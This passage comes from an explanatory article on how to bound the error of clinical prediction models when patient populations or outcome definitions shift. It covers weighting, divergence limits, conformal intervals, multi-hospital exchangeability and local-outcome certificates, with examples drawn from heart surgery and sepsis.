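This is consistent with the weighted certificates, which require every kind of target patient to occur in development. Ben-David and colleagues point out that adding a tiny share of the missing patients to the development data would not change their examples. The weights for those patients would then be very large, and the certificate's margin would be too wide to use. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of patients required grows without limit as the number of possible feature combinations grows. Most of those patients can be unlabelled, which makes their data cheaper to collect.

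The impossibility paper also shows that weighting can make a model much worse. Suppose that everyone in development has the outcome except patients between the 85th and 95th percentiles of age. The model can only choose an age cutoff and predict the outcome for everyone younger. Its best cutoff is the 85th percentile, which makes it wrong only for the oldest 5%.

Suppose the target hospital treats only patients as old as that last 5%. Weighting the development data towards them moves the cut-off up until the model predicts the outcome for all of them. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if they all have the outcome, as they did in development, but raises it from zero to 100% if none of them has it. The analyst sees the same development data and the same target ages in both cases.

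Learning features that look the same at every hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample showing that such features and a low development error do not guarantee a low target error. Removing hospital cues from chest X-rays may be worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will perform well at the target hospital.

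### Limiting how far the risk can move

The analyst can give a useful bound once they can rule out hospitals like B. For example, experts might agree that no patient's odds of the outcome will change by more than a factor of 2. A 6% risk would then stay between 3.1% and 11.3%.

That range just misses a halved risk of 3%, which requires a factor of 2.06. If the rise in patients' predicted risk was real, the death rate at the end of the EuroSCORE study of heart surgery would have been 5.6% without any change in P(Y|X). The actual rate was 2.8%. That difference also requires a factor of 2.06, so a guarantee based on a factor of 2 would have narrowly failed, while one based on 2.1 would have covered the average.

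Another option is to limit the probabilities themselves. Write p(y|x) for the development probability of outcome y given features x, and q(y|x) for the target probability. If q is never more than Γ times p, then:

1. target error = Σ t(x) × q(y|x) × L(x,y)
2. ≤ Γ × Σ t(x) × p(y|x) × L(x,y)
3. = Γ × the weighted development error

Here t(x) is the frequency of features x at the target, and L is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With Γ = 2 and unchanged features, the fever rule's error is at most 36%. If no probability can fall by more than half either, false alarms among patients with fever can rise from 70% to at most 85%, because at least half of their 30% risk must remain. Missed outcomes among the other patients can rise from 5% to at most 10%. The bound on total error therefore falls to 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%.

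Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, limit the overall change in the data rather than the change for each patient. They measure it with an f-divergence:

divergence = Σ old probability × f(new probability / old probability)

The function f is convex and equals zero at 1, so the divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Choosing f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The distributions with a divergence of at most ρ form a "ball" around the development distribution, and the guarantee must hold for the worst one in it.

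For prediction intervals, the solution is simple: make them wide enough to cover more development patients than the target requires. If intervals cover a share β of development patients, the worst coverage in a KL ball is the smallest z for which:

z ln(z/β) + (1 − z) ln[(1 − z)/(1 − β)] ≤ ρ

With the divergence limit ρ set to 0.01, intervals that cover 93.7% of development patients will still cover at least 90% of target patients, apart from sampling error. If the true divergence is 0.09, coverage could fall to about 81%. The guarantee weakens gradually when the limit is wrong, which makes it more useful than one that fails completely.

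Each of these limits allows a different range of risks:

| Limit on the change | A 6% risk could become | A 20% risk could become |
|---|---|---|
| Odds change by at most a factor of 2 | 3.1–11.3% | 11.1–33.3% |
| Probabilities change by at most a factor of 2 | 3.0–12.0% | 10.0–40.0% |
| KL divergence of at most 0.01 | 3.0–9.6% | 14.6–25.8% |

The same KL limit allows a 6% risk to halve but a 20% risk to fall by only about a quarter. In the earlier example, the treatment that helped only patients with poor heart function cut their risk from 20% to 5%, a larger fall than any limit in the table would have allowed.

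### Separate limits on patients and risks

The ball in *Robust Validation* has to contain every change in the data, including changes in features the hospital can observe. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) argue that this makes the intervals unnecessarily wide. They correct for the mix of patients by weighting and apply the worst-case limit only to P(Y|X).

A single KL ball can require much wider intervals than separate limits on covariate shift and change in risk. At the covariate-shift hospital in the fever example, the share of patients with fever rises from 20% to 60%, which is a KL divergence of 0.38. A single ball that allows an additional 0.01 for a change in risk needs a radius of 0.39. To guarantee 90% coverage, the intervals would then have to cover 99.9% of development patients. With 1,000 patients, each interval would have to be wide enough to cover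 the largest error among them. Under separate limits, the intervals need to cover 93.7% of the weighted development patients.

Ai and Ren found the same pattern in simulations with 50 features and 2,000 records each from the development and target data. Ordinary and weighted conformal intervals covered less than the intended 90% of outcomes. The single-ball method often gave infinite intervals. The separate method came close to 90% when its limit matched the true change. Their real-data tests covered education, income and information about COVID-19, so they don't show how well the method works on patient records.

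Newer methods allow other kinds of change. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives coverage for a chosen class of shifts in which features and outcomes can both change. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use unlabelled target data and assume a limit on how much the features can change among cases with the same outcome. That assumption might suit a new scanner. Their method reduced the loss of coverage on standard small-image datasets but made the prediction sets larger. Both approaches still require an assumption about which shifts are possible.

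### Where the limit can come from

Cauchois and colleagues estimate ρ from the development data. They look for groups of patients with similar features for whom the model does badly, then choose ρ so that the intervals also cover those groups. This is a sensible way to prepare for a new mix of patients, but each group keeps the P(Y|X) of the development data, so its results contain no information about how P(Y|X) might change. Cauchois and colleagues call their way of estimating plausible shifts heuristic.

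The two-hospital argument also applies to ρ. Any value calculated from the development data and target features would be the same for hospitals A and B, so these data cannot supply a valid limit on the change in P(Y|X). Ai and Ren suggest estimating ρ from a small sample of target outcomes, or reporting intervals for several values of ρ. Reporting several intervals at least shows doctors how much change would make them too wide to use.

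When alerts prompt treatment that prevents the outcome, a trial of that treatment could supply the limit. Even if staff act on every alert, the recorded risk cannot fall below r(x) × [1 − e(x)], where r(x) is the risk without an alert and e(x) is the share of outcomes that treatment prevents. If treatment prevents at most half of the outcomes for every kind of patient, the recorded risk can fall by at most half. This limit requires no target outcomes, but it assumes that the trial's results apply to the hospital's patients and that alerts do not change how staff record the outcome.

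One could also base a limit on past surgical outcomes, but the change in some groups can be larger than the national average. Among UK patients in their seventies, the odds of death fell by a factor of about 2.4 between 2002 and 2016, after allowing for the rise in their average predicted risk. A limit of 2.1, based on the average patient, would have been too small for this group.

A limit on how much the odds can change is least useful when the outcome is redefined. Among the Mass General Brigham patients who went home from the emergency department, about 60 times as many met the Sepsis-3 definition as met the ASE definition. To cover this group, the limit would have to allow the odds to change by a factor of about 60 in either direction, so a 3% risk could become anything from 0.05% to 65%. Relabelling the old records with the new definition would provide the new risks directly.

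### Testing the model at nine hospitals

Results from many hospitals can support a guarantee even with no limit on how much P(Y|X) differs between hospitals. The hospitals must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any of them could equally well have been the new one.

Suppose developers measure a fixed model's error at nine hospitals and want a bound for a tenth. If the ten hospitals are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest error, so there is at most a 10% chance that the tenth has a higher error than all the others. The highest error among the nine is therefore an upper bound for the tenth with at least 90% probability. Conformal prediction uses the same argument for patients, but here each hospital counts as one observation.

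A 90% guarantee requires at least nine test hospitals if exchangeability is the only assumption. To see why eight are not enough, suppose that one of nine hospitals, chosen at random, has an error of 100% and the others have an error of 10%. The bad hospital is the new one with a probability of 1/9, or 11%, and all eight test hospitals then have an error of 10%. A developer who reports any bound below 100% after seeing eight errors of 10% will therefore be wrong more than 10% of the time. Fewer hospitals could be enough with further assumptions, for example that errors follow a normal distribution across hospitals.

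The argument covers concept shift because it does not depend on why the errors differ. Hospital B can still exist, but if it is equally likely to be any of the ten hospitals, it will usually be among the nine rather than the tenth.

By the same calculation, a single external validation gives a 50% guarantee that the next hospital will do no worse, and two give 67%. This supports the warning in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* that one or two successful validations can be misleading. Across the study's six hospitals, calibration was worse between hospitals whose patients and outcomes differed more. The rank correlation between this difference and calibration error was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. The comparisons reuse the same six hospitals, so they provide less evidence than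 the same number of independent comparisons would.

Lyons and colleagues evaluated the first Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. If a tenth hospital were exchangeable with those nine, its AUROC would be at least 0.54 with 90% probability. This guarantee is valid, but an AUROC of 0.54 is only slightly better than chance.

Nine hospitals are also too few for a 90% guarantee that allows for sampling error in each hospital's result. With 19 hospitals, there is a 95% probability that a new hospital's true error is no higher than the highest true error among the 19. If each hospital tests 1,000 patients, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 3.9 points and another 5% chance of failure. Together they give a 90% guarantee that the new hospital's true error is at most the highest measured error plus 3.9 points.

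This 90% is an average over possible sets of test hospitals and possible new hospitals. Some sets of nine will have unusually good results, and more than a tenth of new hospitals will then do worse than all nine. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of new hospitals will do no worse than the worst test hospital, developers would need to test 29 independently chosen hospitals, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

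A different assumption is that the new hospital's patients are a mixture of the populations already tested. The model's error there is then an average of its errors in those populations, so it can't exceed the highest of them. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that ordinary intervals cover too few patients when the mixture contains more of a difficult population, so analysts need to weight the calibration data to match the new mixture. The mixture assumption can hold under some concept shift. For example, patients at two tested hospitals may have different types of an infection, with the type unrecorded, and a third hospital may have a new mixture of the two types. The assumption fails if the new hospital has a treatment or disease that none of the tested populations had.

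### A later decade or a new definition

Even if hospitals are exchangeable with one another, today's hospitals may not be exchangeable with those of ten years ago. Testing EuroSCORE at every hospital in England and Wales in 2001 would have shown how much hospitals differed that year, but not how much they would all improve by 2011.

Treating years as the exchangeable units doesn't work either. If ten years were exchangeable, the chance of the error rising every year would be 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. A steady trend like the one in heart surgery is therefore strong evidence that the order of the years matters.

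Exchangeability fails when the new hospital defines the outcome differently from the test hospitals. Relabelling the records at all the test hospitals under the new definition could restore it. Mass General Brigham applied three definitions to the same encounters at its nine hospitals. The model's developers had trained it on earlier patients from those hospitals, so a tenth hospital that contributed no training data would not be exchangeable with them, and the lowest AUROC under each definition would not give a 90% guarantee for it.

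Alerts create a similar difference between silent tests and live use. Nine hospitals that hid the scores from staff are not exchangeable with a tenth that acts on them. If all ten used the same alerts and similar response procedures, the guarantee could cover the model's recorded performance under those conditions.

### Certificates from local outcomes

A hospital that has outcomes for its own patients can use the ordinary bound again, whatever kind of shift occurred. With 500 randomly chosen patients, the margin is 5.5 points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 3,750 patients. If the hospital also wants to refit the model, it should use separate patients to compute the bound, because the bound holds only for a model fitted without the patients used to test it.

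*A theory of learning from different domains* describes a way to use old and new outcomes together when local ones are scarce. Developers train the model to minimise a combined error that gives a weight α to local patients and 1 − α to development patients. The combined error differs from the local error by at most:

(1 − α) × (half the difference in features + λ)

If the features are identical, λ is 20% and α is 0.8, the difference is at most 4 points. This approach may produce a better model, but λ is still unknown, so the certificate should use only local patients.

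The certificate covers the average error among patients like those in the sample, with outcomes recorded the same way, but not the error in each subgroup. It describes the period when those patients received care, so if results take a long time to arrive, it is already old when the hospital issues it. In breast screening, where confirmation can take three years, a software upgrade may have changed the mammograms by then.

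The hospital cannot tell from the data how long the certificate will remain valid. If it assumes that the error changes by at most v points a month, it can add v for each month since the average patient in the sample received care. The table shows the result for a hospital that collects 100 outcomes a month and allows for a change of 0.5 points a month.

| Length of sample | Patients | Sampling margin | Allowance for change | Total |
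|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 300 | 7.1 points | 0.8 points | 7.8 points |
| 9 months | 900 | 4.1 points | 2.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 24 months | 2,400 | 2.5 points | 6.0 points | 8.5 points |

The nine-month sample gives the tightest bound. A longer sample reduces sampling error but includes too many patients from too long ago. After the sample ends, the bound grows by 0.5 points each month until the hospital renews the certificate.

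*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes another approach to gradual change, which is to give recent patients more weight. This reduces the allowance for change, but it also reduces the effective number of patients. It does not predict when the next sudden change will occur.

In heart surgery, EuroSCORE's ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell by about 7% to 8% a year. A typical hospital records roughly 42 deaths in three years, which gives a 95% interval of about 30 to 57 deaths. By the time the hospital has recorded enough deaths to detect the drift, its oldest results are out of date. National data would allow a guarantee based on much more recent results, but only for the country as a whole.

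A new sepsis definition usually has a known starting date, which makes it easier to plan the certificate's renewal. The hospital can relabel recent records under the new definition before that date and issue a new certificate the day the definition takes effect. The new certificate remains useful until there is a change in the definition, the patients or the way doctors order tests and treatment.

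Renewed certificates can be most misleading when alerts prevent the outcome. In the earlier example, a certificate based on local outcomes would give a 20% risk for patients whose risk without alerts is 40%. If the hospital switched off the alerts because of that certificate, the certificate would no longer apply. To certify the risk without alerts, the hospital would need outcomes from patients whose alerts it withheld at random.
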